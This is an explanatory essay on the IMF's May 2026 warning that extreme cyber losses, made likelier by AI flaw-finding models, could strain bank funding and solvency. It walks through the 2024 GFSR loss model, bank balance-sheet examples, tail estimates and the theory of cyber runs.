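# How the IMF's May 2026 analysis links extreme cyber losses to bank funding and solvency stress

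## What the IMF said in May 2026 and the banking terms it relies on

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the global financial system. Twice a year it publishes the Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR), which assesses risks to banks and markets, including those from cyber incidents. A cyber incident is an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. Examples include the theft of a customer file and a faulty software update that takes a payment system offline for a day. A cyberattack is a cyber incident that someone causes deliberately.

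A bank owes most of its money to people and firms who can ask for it back at short notice. If a cyber incident frightens them or stops the bank from paying them, the damage can far exceed the cost of repairing the computers. In May 2026 the IMF stated a broad version of this worry in one sentence and linked it to artificial intelligence (AI).

### The post of 7 May 2026

Near the top of *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), a blog post of about a thousand words, the IMF writes that its analysis suggests extreme losses from cyber incidents "could trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets".

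Newspapers mistook the IMF's post for a larger publication. Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026) calls it "a new report" and then a study. City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis* does much the same, and says the liquidity pressures and solvency concerns would arise "across banks and financial institutions". That is a reasonable reading, but the post doesn't use the word "bank".

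Three IMF officials wrote the May 2026 post, according to the byline on its August 2026 Arabic translation, Adrian, Gaidosch and Ravikumar's *ارتفاع مخاطر الاستقرار المالي مع تغذية الذكاء الاصطناعي للهجمات السيبرانية* (2026). Tobias Adrian is the IMF's Financial Counsellor and runs its Monetary and Capital Markets Department, Tamas Gaidosch is a senior cyber security expert there, and Rangachary Ravikumar is a senior financial sector expert. The post is therefore a good guide to what the Fund's specialists believe, but it is not a study and has no data or method that a reader could check.

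Its reasoning starts from shared technology. Financial firms run on the same software, the same cloud services and the same networks for payments and data. Advanced AI models reduce the time and money it takes to find and exploit flaws, so attackers become likelier to discover weaknesses in several widely used systems at once. Cyber risk, the IMF concludes, is increasingly a risk of correlated failures: several institutions failing together because they share a cause, such as a flaw in a program they all use. The financial consequences come last. "Confidence effects, payment disruptions, liquidity strains, and fire-sale dynamics" could follow, on the condition that the trouble hits several institutions simultaneously. (A fire sale is a forced, hurried sale of assets that pushes their price below what a patient seller would get.)

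The IMF also argues that a cyberattack can spread from one sector to another because energy, telecommunications and public services rely on the same digital infrastructure as banks.

The post makes two claims about finance. A sentence near the top concerns the size of a loss, and a later passage concerns how many institutions are in trouble at the same time. These problems have different causes, and neither implies the other. One bank can lose two billion dollars to a fraud while every other bank opens as usual, and a faulty update can stop forty banks for a morning at little cost to each. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other, and the post does not explain how they fit together.

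The IMF's May post was prompted by Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a longer June paper by the post's three writers and two colleagues, describes how Mythos discovered thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws during internal testing, one of them 27 years old. In May the IMF treated the release as a sign of how quickly the danger was growing. It noted that few people yet had access to such models and that closed, specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code, but it expected both protections to erode quickly.

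The post is worded cautiously throughout: losses "could" cause strains, and AI-driven risks could destabilise the system "if not managed carefully". A month later, the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was blunter, warning that advanced AI models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system" (Stan, 2026, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*). Because the two differ in tone, a citation of "the IMF" on this subject is clearer if it specifies the post or Georgieva.

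### What lies behind "IMF analysis"

The post gives no estimates of losses, deposit withdrawals or bank capital, and its only numeral is in a product name, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also doesn't name the analysis it refers to, but the wording clearly points to one from spring 2024.

In April 2024, Barbosa, Chen and six colleagues at the IMF published *Cyber Risk: A Growing Concern for Macrofinancial Stability* as Chapter 3 of the Global Financial Stability Report. Most of the losses in their data were small, but a few incidents had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They wrote that losses of that kind could cause "liquidity problems for firms and even jeopardize their solvency". The accompanying IMF blog post, *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability*, rephrased this as "funding problems for companies". In May 2026, the IMF instead wrote of "funding strains" and "solvency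 concerns", in a sentence that did not mention companies.

Dropping those words changes the meaning. The 2024 statement covered firms of every kind, including retailers, manufacturers and service companies. Barbosa and colleagues illustrated it with Equifax, an American credit reporting agency that lost the data of about 150 million consumers in 2017. The rating agency Moody's later lowered its outlook on Equifax from stable to negative, but that is some way short of insolvency, and Equifax is not a bank. The chapter's estimate of an extreme loss, $2.5 billion, is about eight times the yearly operating income of the average firm in the data, and a loss that large could bankrupt an ordinary company. A bank usually holds far more cash and saleable securities than an industrial firm and can often borrow from a central bank, but its creditors can withdraw their money in an afternoon. Extending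 the statement from firms to banks may well be right, but it needs a separate argument.

The words "disrupt broader markets" come from a different passage in the 2024 chapter. There, Barbosa and colleagues warn that a serious incident at one financial institution could make people lose faith in the whole financial system, and that at worst investors would dump assets or depositors would run on banks. They attribute the damage to lost trust and don't mention how much money the incident cost. The May 2026 sentence therefore joins a statement about big losses at firms in general to one about lost trust in financial institutions. If read as a single causal chain, it means that big losses cause everything that follows, which Barbosa and colleagues did not argue in 2024.

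Later publications rely on the same 2024 evidence. In their June paper, Adrian and colleagues cite the 2024 GFSR when they say that cyber incidents can disrupt payments, undermine confidence and spread between institutions. (Their reference list calls it Chapter 2 and gets the title slightly wrong.) They add new figures on the speed of attacks but none on deposits or capital. In October, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, called cyber disruptions "a growing source of systemic risk" and linked those words to the May post, which itself relies on work that the IMF finished two years before Mythos existed. Ravikumar also co-wrote the 2024 chapter, which helps explain the continuity.

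The May post added a new account of AI. In 2024, Barbosa and colleagues wrote a few paragraphs about AI, mostly on persuasive phishing messages, deepfake fraud and leaks of training data. By 2026, the concern was AI that finds flaws in widely used software. This makes a bad incident more likely, but does not by itself explain what happens to a bank's deposits or capital afterwards.

Adrian and colleagues seem aware of this. Their June recommendations include asking authorities to extend cyber exercises to capital, liquidity, funding stress and fire sales, to help supervisors judge "whether operational shocks could plausibly become systemic". This suggests that they consider the question unsettled.

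### A bank's balance sheet

"Funding strains" and "solvency concerns" are different problems. A hypothetical bank with $100 billion of assets shows how they differ.

| What the bank owns | $ billion | How the bank pays for it | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities it can sell at once | 20 | Deposits of households | 50 |
| Loans to households and firms | 80 | Deposits of firms and institutions | 30 |
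| | | Bonds it has issued | 12 |
| | | Capital | 8 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The two sides are always equal because capital is defined as the bank's assets (100) minus its debts (92). It is not a store of cash. Capital belongs to the shareholders, so they bear losses before anyone else. A bank is solvent as long as its capital is above zero, but regulators require much more than that and step in before it reaches zero.

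A bank's funding is the deposits and borrowing that finance its assets. Wholesale deposits, which come from firms and institutions, are usually large and quickly withdrawn.

Suppose a cyberattack makes the wholesale depositors nervous and they withdraw all 30 within a week. The bank pays the first 20 from its cash and securities but cannot pay the other 10, because its remaining 80 of assets are sound loans that borrowers will repay over years. Its remaining debts are 72, so its capital is still 8 and it is solvent. It has a liquidity problem, which the post calls a funding strain. A lender willing to wait, typically the central bank, can solve the problem by advancing 10 against the loans.

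Now suppose nobody withdraws anything, but the incident costs the bank 9 in stolen money, compensation and fines. It pays from its cash and securities, which fall to 11. Its assets are now 91 and its debts still 92, so its capital is minus 1. The bank is insolvent, even though its cash machines work and every payment goes through. More time does not help, and neither does another loan, since a loan adds as much to the bank's debts as to its assets. The bank needs new capital, or somebody must take the loss.

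According to the chapter, an extreme loss at a financial firm is about $2.2 billion. That would cut this bank's capital from $8 billion to $5.8 billion, a serious loss that the bank would survive.

Each problem can also cause the other. If the solvent bank that still owes departing depositors 10 cannot borrow from the central bank or any other lender, it has to sell loans quickly, and buyers offer 80 cents on the dollar. To raise 10 it must sell loans worth 12.5, which reduces its capital from 8 to 5.5. If the households run as well and total withdrawals reach 52, the bank has to sell loans worth 40 for 32, and the loss of 8 uses up its capital. The run and the fire sale cause all of the losses in this example, since the attack destroyed nothing of value and no borrower defaulted.

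Solvency problems can also cause funding problems. Depositors who learn that a loss has wiped out most of a bank's capital have good reason to withdraw early, because those who wait may not get all their money back. "Solvency concerns" are doubts, so depositors may act on them even when they are mistaken. A cyber incident is especially likely to raise such doubts because, if an attacker has tampered with the bank's records, even its managers may be unable to show for several days that its assets exceed its debts.

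The IMF's sentence covers two routes. In the first, an extreme loss reduces a bank's capital, which then leads funders to withdraw. The second doesn't depend on an extreme loss, because a scare or an outage can drain the bank's funding, and forced asset sales then reduce its capital.

### Three channels from an incident to the financial system

All of this concerns a single bank. To extend the analysis to the whole system, Barbosa and colleagues use a framework that Adelmann and others at the IMF set out in 2020. It has three channels, which the 2024 chapter shows in a diagram.

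The channel closest to the balance sheet is loss of confidence. An incident such as a data breach makes customers doubt that the bank is viable, and they withdraw their deposits. Barbosa and colleagues borrow the term "cyber run" for this. They add that the resulting liquidity risk could turn into a solvency problem and spread to related institutions. The liquidity risk would become a solvency problem through a fire sale of assets.

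Lack of substitutes matters when an attack stops an institution whose job nobody else can take over at short notice, such as a clearing house, a central bank, a big bank at the centre of a payment system or a major cloud provider. Its users then cannot pay or trade, even if they are financially healthy and their depositors are calm. In the example above, the bank might hold 20 in liquid assets and be unable to send any of it.

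Interconnectedness, the broadest of the three, can be financial or technological. Financial links spread losses and missed payments between institutions through interbank loans, settlement systems or holdings of the same securities. Technological links expose institutions that run the same software to the same flaw. Interconnectedness covers the "correlated failures" in the May 2026 post. It also covers the post's fire sales, because a bank that sells securities in a hurry lowers the value of the same securities held by other institutions.

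The channels overlap in practice, since an outage at a bank with no substitute will also frighten depositors. The scheme is still useful, and it reveals something odd about the sentence from May. The chain in the diagram starts from data or systems that are unavailable, corrupted or exposed, not from a sum of money. Losses appear later, as credit and market losses that spread from the original incident. An "extreme loss" in the chapter's own estimates is the direct cost that a firm reports after an incident, so it does not start any of the three channels. It can add to the loss of confidence if depositors find out and care. But a low-cost incident that stops payments for three days might do more harm to the system than an expensive one that ends in a fine.

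The 2024 diagram shows AI to one side, next to quantum computing, as something that could amplify cyber risks in general. In the May 2026 post, AI is central to the argument.

### Has any cyber incident been systemic?

Barbosa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic" and that no significant cyber run had occurred. They did report a close call in November 2023, when a ransomware attack on the American arm of China's largest bank, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, temporarily disrupted trading in US government bonds.

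Whether a cyberattack is systemic depends largely on the size of the system. The IMF also mentioned an attack on Lesotho's central bank that disrupted the national payment system and prevented the country's banks from making transactions. That attack was presumably systemic for Lesotho, so the IMF's finding makes most sense as a statement about large economies and the world as a whole.

Read that way, it appears to hold at the end of 2026, because officials still describe a systemic cyber shock as something to prepare for. In June Adrian and colleagues said they aimed to strengthen the financial system "ahead of a systemic cyber shock". They cited an outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a technical fault in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 as proof that operational trouble can reach core markets. At the end of August Andrew Bailey called cyber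 risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors cross-border risks for the G20 group of large economies. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, he asked firms to prepare for severe scenarios in which several of them suffer disruption at once.

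The October 2026 GFSR is more reserved than Bailey. It singles out three dangers: a fall in AI-related share prices, a jump in government bond yields, and cyber threats. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises the GFSR as saying that none of these need threaten financial stability by itself, but that they could become systemic if existing weaknesses in the financial system amplify them. The foreword to the European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) is no more dramatic, and describes rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers as amplifying operational risk.

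Barbosa and colleagues had data on more than 170,000 cyber events at about 90,000 companies. None of those events had brought down a financial system, which makes the danger of such a collapse hard to measure. Their evidence on cyber runs therefore comes from the modest withdrawals that followed ordinary attacks on American banks, and from calculations of what would happen to large banks if far more depositors left.

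## How large an extreme cyber loss is and how the IMF estimates it

Most cyber incidents cost little. Barbosa and colleagues took their figures from Advisen, a commercial database of cyber losses compiled from press reports, regulators and breach notices. Between 2012 and 2023, the median loss a firm reported was about $0.4 million, and three-quarters of losses were below $2.8 million. Deliberate attacks cost more than accidents, but their median loss was still only about $0.5 million. Most ransomware attacks and malicious data breaches cost no more than $12 million.

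The IMF puts an extreme cyber loss at $2.5 billion, more than 6,000 times the median. Too few incidents come close to that size to estimate their frequency by counting them, so Barbosa and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest recorded losses and derived the $2.5 billion figure from it.

All of these are direct losses, meaning repair costs, fines, ransoms and income lost during an outage. Firms seldom report indirect losses, such as damage to their reputation, customers who leave later and extra spending on security.

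### Fitting a curve to the worst loss of each year

The chapter's online annex, the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), sets out the method. For each country and year, the IMF keeps only the largest loss that any firm reported and discards the rest. It then fits a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family of curves for the largest value in each period. Engineers use the same curves for things like the highest flood of the year. If M is the year's largest loss, the chance that M is no bigger than some amount x is

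P(M ≤ x) = exp( −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) )

The location μ sets the level of losses in an ordinary year, and the scale σ sets how much losses vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. When ξ is high, the probability falls slowly, so enormous losses are rare but still likely enough to matter.

Turning the formula round gives the amount that the year's largest loss stays below with probability p:

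Q(p) = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln p)^(−ξ) − 1]

When p is 0.5, this is the largest loss in a median year. When p is 0.9, it is the level that the largest loss exceeds in one year out of ten, which the IMF calls an "extreme loss".

The IMF divides each country's largest cyber loss of the year by the average operating income of firms in that country, because a loss of $100 million means something different in the United States and in Singapore. It converts the results back into dollars at the end. The IMF could not match enough victims to their accounts to divide by each victim's own income, which would have made more sense. This is why the chapter compares the $2.5 billion with the income of an "average firm". The firm with the largest cyber loss in a country is probably not average, and a very large firm might find the same loss much easier to bear.

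Each country has its own starting value for location and scale, while the shape is the same for every country. In the baseline version, location and scale also depend on the country's rank by economic size and on a United Nations index of its telecommunications. Bigger economies have a higher location but a lower scale, so their usual worst loss is larger but their very worst losses are somewhat contained. The IMF suggests those losses may be contained because major institutions in bigger economies are better prepared.

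The IMF uses Bayesian estimation. It starts with a broad range of possible values for each parameter, centred on zero, and uses the data to work out which are more plausible. A simulation then draws 30,000 sets of parameters in proportion to their plausibility. The draws for the shape parameter average 1.32, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

Finally, the IMF takes weighted averages of the countries' location and scale parameters to make a single curve, so the "country" in its headline results is a composite.

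The IMF drops countries with fewer than ten recorded losses a year, which leaves 6,949 losses from 13 countries, all of them rich except India. It then keeps only the largest loss for each country in each year. Thirteen countries over the eleven years from 2012 to 2022 could have supplied 143 of these maxima, but the baseline has 46. If all 13 countries are among them, the separate starting values for each country's location and scale alone are 26 quantities to estimate from 46 observations.

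### The results for 2017 and 2021

| Largest cyber loss in a country in a year | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, median year | $58 million | $141 million |
| All firms, exceeded one year in ten | $536 million | $2.49 billion |
| Financial firms, median year | $21 million | $152 million |
| Financial firms, exceeded one year in ten | $285 million | $2.25 billion |

The model describes the largest loss among all the firms in a country in one year. People often misread its results as the risk that a particular firm faces, and the chapter's wording encourages this. Above the relevant chart, Barbosa and colleagues write that the probability of "a firm" experiencing a $2.5 billion loss is about once every ten years. The IMF's April 2024 blog post gives the $2.5 billion figure without explaining that it is the largest loss in one country in one year. In a country with 10,000 equally exposed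 firms, a one-in-ten chance that some firm loses $2.5 billion this year means a chance of about one in 100,000 for any given firm. Real firms are not equally exposed, and a very large bank must face a higher risk than that, but the model does not show how much higher.

The estimate also applies only to countries where incidents are recorded regularly, as Barbosa and colleagues explain in a footnote, so it does not cover Lesotho.

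The model estimates the one-in-ten-year loss for a single financial firm, in one country and one year, at $2.25 billion. That is nearly as much as the $2.5 billion in direct losses that, according to the chapter, all financial firms worldwide reported from 2020 to 2023. The reported total will grow as late reports come in, but the $2.25 billion estimate still comes mostly from the model's curve, and there is little experience to check it against.

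The one-in-ten-year loss for all firms more than quadrupled in the four years from 2017, but comparing two years is not enough to tell a trend from a fluctuation. The IMF notes in the annex that this level "fluctuates substantially over time".

Another problem is that the IMF's equations, as written, contain no term for the year. Location and scale can change over time only through a country's economic rank and its telecommunications index, and both change slowly for rich countries. The rest of the increase must come from changes in average operating income or in the weights used to combine countries, so some of it may reflect which countries happened to have large recorded losses in 2021.

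The more losses a country records, the larger its largest loss is likely to be, even if the typical incident is no worse. With a shape parameter of 1.32, doubling the number of recorded incidents multiplies the typical yearly maximum by roughly 2.5 (2 to the power 1.32). The median maximum rose by a factor of 2.4 between 2017 and 2021. Barbosa and colleagues report that the number of cyberattacks almost doubled compared with the years before the pandemic, but say that better reporting may account for part of the rise. More attacks, or more reports of them, could therefore explain the whole increase in the median, but only about half of the increase in the one-in-ten-year loss.

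### Why the curve cannot say much about worse years

A loss of $2.5 billion or more is expected in one year in ten. Supervisors who worry about financial crises also want to know how large the loss would be in the worst year in a hundred, which depends almost entirely on the shape of the loss distribution.

The following calculation is an illustration, not an IMF estimate. It extends the curve through the two 2021 figures for all firms, $141 million in a median year and $2.49 billion at the one-in-ten level. With the baseline shape of 1.32, the term (−ln p)^(−ξ) in the second formula equals 1.6 in a median year, 19.5 at the one-in-ten level and 434 at the one-in-a-hundred level. The increase from 1.6 to 19.5 corresponds to $2.35 billion, or about $131 million per unit. At that rate, the one-in-a-hundred loss is about $57 billion above the median-year loss.

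The table also shows this for other shape values. The values 1.10 and 1.54 are one standard deviation below and above the baseline, and 0.88 is the lowest in the annex's six versions of the model.

| Shape ξ | One-in-a-hundred-year loss | Average yearly maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | $23 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 1.10 | $35 billion | no finite value |
| 1.32 (baseline) | $57 billion | no finite value |
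| 1.54 | $93 billion | no finite value |

All four curves give the same loss for the median year and for the one-in-ten year, but their estimates for the one-in-a-hundred year differ by a factor of four. The data cannot show which estimate is right, because with 46 observations only four or five should lie above the one-in-ten level and probably none above the one-in-a-hundred level. The chapter's chart of individual losses stops at $3 billion.

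In the worst tenth of years, losses start at $2.5 billion. On the baseline curve, they would exceed $6.6 billion in half of those years.

The average loss in the table's last column has no finite value on the baseline curve because larger losses don't become rare fast enough. An average counts each loss by its size multiplied by its probability, and on this curve a loss ten times as large is only about 5.7 times as rare. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion therefore add about 1.75 times as much to the average as those between $1 billion and $10 billion. Losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion add 1.75 times as much again, and the pattern continues, so the sum grows without limit. When the shape is below 1, a loss ten times as large is more than ten times as rare, so each band adds less than the one before it and the average is finite.

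The formula puts no limit on losses, although a real firm can lose no more than everything it has. The infinite average still matters in practice because the average of past losses depends mainly on the largest loss so far and jumps with each new record. On the baseline curve, ten times as many years of data would typically give an average about twice as high. An insurer that charged the average of past claims would charge too little, and would find this out suddenly when the next record loss occurred.

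If the baseline is right, any forecast of the "expected" extreme loss is therefore close to meaningless. A forecaster can still estimate the level that losses exceed in one year out of ten, because that level has a definite value on every curve, but the estimate is reliable only within the range of observed losses.

The baseline estimate suggests an infinite average loss but doesn't prove it, because a shape of 1, the threshold between a finite and an infinite average, is about one and a half standard deviations below the estimate. The choice of baseline from the six versions is also debatable. The IMF says it based the choice on the AIC and BIC, two standard scores that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, and on the "intuitiveness of the results". Lower scores are better, and the version with a shape of 0.88 has the best scores on both measures (443 against the baseline's 461,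 and 503 against 521). It is also the only version with a finite average. The IMF must therefore have chosen its baseline for intuitiveness, and there may be good reasons for that.

### What share prices reveal about indirect losses

Because firms rarely report indirect losses, Barbosa and colleagues tried to infer them from stock prices. If investors value a company correctly, the fall in its market value after an incident should reflect the full cost they expect from it, including lost customers.

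The IMF used 836 incidents at listed firms between January 2012 and May 2023. For each incident, it estimated how the firm's shares normally move with the market, its dividends and its earnings, and treated any movement this pattern did not explain as the effect of the incident. It excluded incidents with less than 120 days of earlier data and any within a year of another at the same firm.

Across all incidents, share prices barely reacted. After the 644 malicious incidents, they fell by an average of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over the day of the incident and the next two days, though Barbosa and colleagues say the effect is not statistically strong. Small firms, the bottom quarter by total assets, lost between 0.3 and almost 0.6 percent. Disruptions of networks and websites caused the largest falls. This matters for banks because it suggests that investors worry more about a company that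 can't operate than about one that has lost some data.

Barbosa and colleagues estimate that these reactions reduce market value by up to $90 million, substantially more than the direct losses firms report. The fall in market value exceeded the reported direct loss in about 90 percent of cases. On this evidence, the IMF wrote in its 2024 blog post that indirect losses are "substantially higher".

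The dollar figures are less reliable than the percentages. According to the annex, the IMF calculated the effect on market value only from incidents where the abnormal return was negative. Because share prices fluctuate randomly, about half of the firms would show an unexplained fall even if the incidents had no effect, and counting only those firms would produce a large apparent loss. At a company worth $45 billion, a fall of 0.2 percent is $90 million. Almost any random movement at such a company exceeds the $0.4 million that a typical incident costs, so the 90 percent figure is not surprising either.

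In other respects the study may understate the damage. It removes market-wide movements, so its results would miss part of the effect of an attack serious enough to pull down every share price. It covers three days, whereas regulators may take years to impose a fine. It also excludes credit reporting agencies, and so presumably Equifax. The safest reading is that investors react little to ordinary cyberattacks, since the study provides little evidence about extreme ones.

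### An earlier IMF estimate for the whole financial sector

*Cyber Risk for the Financial Sector*, an IMF working paper (Bouveret, 2018), estimated the total that cyberattacks cost financial institutions in a year, whereas the chapter models only the single worst loss in a country.

The data came from ORX News, a collection of publicly reported incidents kept by a consortium of financial firms. It included 341 attacks on financial institutions from 2009 to 2017, about a third of which had a loss figure. The median loss was $4.7 million and the mean was $66 million. Much of that gap came from a 2014 case in which fraudsters exploited *boletos*, a type of Brazilian payment slip, at more than 30 banks. It caused an estimated $4.0 billion of losses, about three-fifths of the dataset's $6.5 billion total. The largest of the other losses were mostly at smaller institutions, and Bouveret found no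 general link between an institution's size and the size of its loss.

Bouveret modeled the total yearly loss from the number of attacks and the cost of each. The number of attacks varies randomly around an average of 990 a year, taken from Advisen. The cost of each attack follows a lognormal distribution up to $119 million, which suits data with many small values and a few large ones, and a generalized Pareto distribution above that, which describes extreme values. Bouveret then simulated 10,000 years, drawing a number of attacks for each year and a cost for each attack.

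In the average simulated year, the losses were $97 billion, or 9 percent of the net income of a worldwide sample of banks. In the worst one percent of years, they exceeded $201 billion. A severe scenario with twice the highest number of attacks yet seen in a year gave an average loss of $268 billion, or 26 percent of net income. When Bouveret gave each attack a 20 percent chance of hitting more than one firm, the baseline average rose to $127 billion.

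An average of $97 billion a year is hard to reconcile with the almost $12 billion of reported direct losses that Barbosa and colleagues count at financial firms over two decades. Under-reporting surely explains part of the difference, but the way Bouveret combined the data probably explains more. The number of attacks comes from a database that includes many minor incidents, while the cost per attack comes from one that relies on public reports, which are more likely to cover large incidents. Multiplying the two therefore gives minor incidents the average cost of publicly reported ones. Bouveret lists the mixing of datasets among the paper's weaknesses and calls the estimates illustrative. The result also depends on the choice of curve. A lognormal distribution for all losses fits the historical data better than the two-part curve and lowers the yearly average to $38 billion.

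The two IMF estimates differ most in the tail. Bouveret's tail has a shape of 0.45, with alternative versions giving 0.39 and 0.24, while the chapter's has a shape of 1.32. In theory, individual losses and yearly maxima should have the same shape if the losses come from the same population. Here the populations differ, since Bouveret looked only at attacks on financial institutions and the chapter's baseline covers all incidents at all firms, but the gap is still large. A loss ten times as rare is about three times as large with a shape of 0.45, and about 21 times as large with 1.32. Applying Bouveret's shape to the chapter's two 2021 points, in the same illustrative way as before, gives a one-in-a-hundred-year loss of about $10 billion instead of $57 billion.

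### Losses that are missing from the data

Both estimates rely on what firms disclose. Many countries don't require firms to report cyber incidents, and firms that worry about their reputation have a reason not to. British financial authorities received 49 reports of cyberattacks in 2017, which Bouveret takes as a sign of serious under-reporting. In another IMF working paper, *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector*, Khiaonarong and Zheng (2026) add that information on incidents is often confidential because it could move markets, and that data collectors define incidents differently from one another. The University of Maryland database they use attributes 9 percent of cyber events from 2014 to 2023 to the financial sector, while the share in Advisen is almost one-fifth.

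The gaps affect some numbers more than others. Small losses are the easiest to hide and the least likely to interest a journalist, so the true typical loss may be even lower than $0.4 million. Missing small losses hardly affect the GEV model, which excludes them anyway, but a concealed loss of a billion dollars would. A listed company would struggle to hide a loss that large, but a state-owned or private company might manage it.

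A more important omission is the combined loss from an incident that hits many firms, because the model counts one firm at a time. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Bouveret puts the damage to five multinationals at $1.3 billion or more, including about $310 million at Merck, $300 million at FedEx and $100 million at Mondelez. The yearly maximum for the United States can include at most one of those three American losses. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition*, an older collection of 103 extreme events from a five-year period, NotPetya alone accounts for nearly 20 percent of all the money lost. An incident that costs each of fifty banks $50 million would have little effect in the IMF's model, since no single loss would reach even the median maximum. Yet the May 2026 post is mainly about incidents that strike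 many institutions together.

### Newer figures

The IMF's estimates are for 2021 and use data that predate Mythos. The data end in 2021 according to the chapter, but in 2022 according to the annex.

Later evidence from other sources is mixed. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), an American research firm's study of incidents from 2008 to 2024, finds that the median loss rose 15-fold, from $190,000 to almost $3 million. The US government's cybersecurity agency sponsored the work, according to the press release, Cyentia Institute's *Gov-Sponsored Study* (2025). A podcast summary of the study, *150,000 Incidents Prove Time Is the Variable That Matters*, puts the 95th percentile at $32 million, so one incident in twenty costs more than that. The yearly probability of an incident more than doubled for firms with revenue below $1 billion but halved for those above $100 billion. The largest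 firms still suffer incidents far more often than small firms do. But if the risk is falling at the companies that can lose billions, extreme losses need not have risen as sharply as the median.

Insurance claims look more reassuring. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* reports around 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier. The severity of claims fell by more than 50 percent and the number of large claims by around 30 percent, which the insurer attributes to larger companies' years of spending on security. But companies that buy cyber insurance are probably better protected than others, and half a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a risk that materialises once a decade.

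None of these sources estimates the largest loss in a country in a year, so none can replace the $2.5 billion. They also end before the spring of 2026. *When machines attack* (2026), a September paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, calls the most advanced AI models a "game changer" for cyber threats but also describes large benefits for defenders, so the net effect on losses is uncertain. With a tail as heavy as the IMF's baseline, if AI doubled the number of successful attacks without making them more destructive, the one-in-ten-year loss would still rise from $2.5 billion to more than $6 billion.

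## How a cyber incident can drain a bank's funding

Depositors rarely know how much a cyber incident has cost their bank. They see that the bank's app has stopped working, or that an attack on it is in the news, and decide whether to leave their money there.

A cyber run is a rapid withdrawal of deposits in response to a cyber incident. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford University, and Joshua Younger, then a managing director at JPMorgan Chase, described how one might unfold in *Cyber Runs* (2019). They knew of no earlier work on the question. Barbosa and colleagues drew on much of Duffie and Younger's reasoning in the IMF's 2024 chapter.

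### Why depositors might leave a sound bank

In an ordinary bank run, depositors fear that the bank will not repay them, either because it has made bad loans or because other depositors will withdraw the available cash first.

In a cyber run, depositors fear that they won't be able to use their money when they need it. Suppose a company has to pay its staff on Friday, and its treasurer reads on Tuesday that attackers have broken into the company's bank. The treasurer has good reason to move the money at once, even if the bank is solvent. Duffie and Younger focus mainly on wholesale depositors, such as large firms and investment funds, because they have payments like this to make every day.

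What usually slows a run may also work less well. Deposit insurance repays customers when a bank fails, but it doesn't pay a company's wages while the bank's systems are down. Long relationships with a bank make depositors slower to leave in ordinary runs, but Duffie and Younger doubt that this would help much in a cyber run, because a customer who moves money to keep access to it is not questioning the bank's finances. They also expect a cyber run to be faster, since operational trouble usually develops more quickly than credit trouble. Even runs caused by credit trouble can be fast. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, institutional investors pulled more than 10 percent a day at the peak out of money market funds that held company debt.

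One objection is that an attack that shuts down a bank's systems also prevents depositors from wiring their money out.

Depositors at other banks can still leave. If attackers hit Bank A, the treasurer of a firm that uses Bank B has to consider that Bank B may be next, or that other large depositors will think so and withdraw first. Duffie and Younger think a cyber run would spread this way. The 2008 episode gives their view some support, because most of the money withdrawn from those funds came from ones with no significant exposure to Lehman.

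Lenders can also stop funding a bank without using its systems. Some large American banks have securities arms that each borrow more than $100 billion overnight against securities in the repo market, and those lenders can simply decide not to lend again the next morning. Depositors who have been locked out for three days can leave as soon as the bank reopens. An outage therefore delays a run but doesn't rule one out. The delay is useful if the bank can explain what happened and show that its records are intact.

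Barbosa and colleagues think that no significant cyber run has occurred because cyber incidents have had little effect on financial transactions. If they are right, depositors have rarely faced the serious disruption to transactions that is expected to cause a run.

### Duffie and Younger's test of large American banks

To find out whether banks could survive a cyber run, Duffie and Younger started from the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR), a rule that regulators brought in after the 2008 crisis:

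LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows assumed over 30 days of stress

High-quality liquid assets (HQLA) are cash, central bank reserves and securities that a bank can quickly turn into cash with little loss. The minimum ratio is 100 percent. To estimate outflows, regulators assign each kind of funding a run-off rate, the share they assume will leave within the 30 days. The US rates are 3 percent for stable retail deposits, 25 percent for "operational" wholesale deposits, which firms use for payroll, payments and settlement, and 40 percent for other wholesale deposits. Banks may then subtract some of the cash they expect to receive.

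The hypothetical $100 billion bank from earlier had $50 billion in household deposits, $30 billion in wholesale deposits and $20 billion in liquid assets. With run-off rates of 3 percent for household deposits and 40 percent for wholesale deposits, its assumed outflows are $1.5 billion and $12 billion, or $13.5 billion in total. Its LCR is therefore 148 percent, well above the 100 percent minimum. The bank still ran out of cash in the earlier example because its wholesale depositors withdrew all $30 billion, not the $12 billion assumed here.

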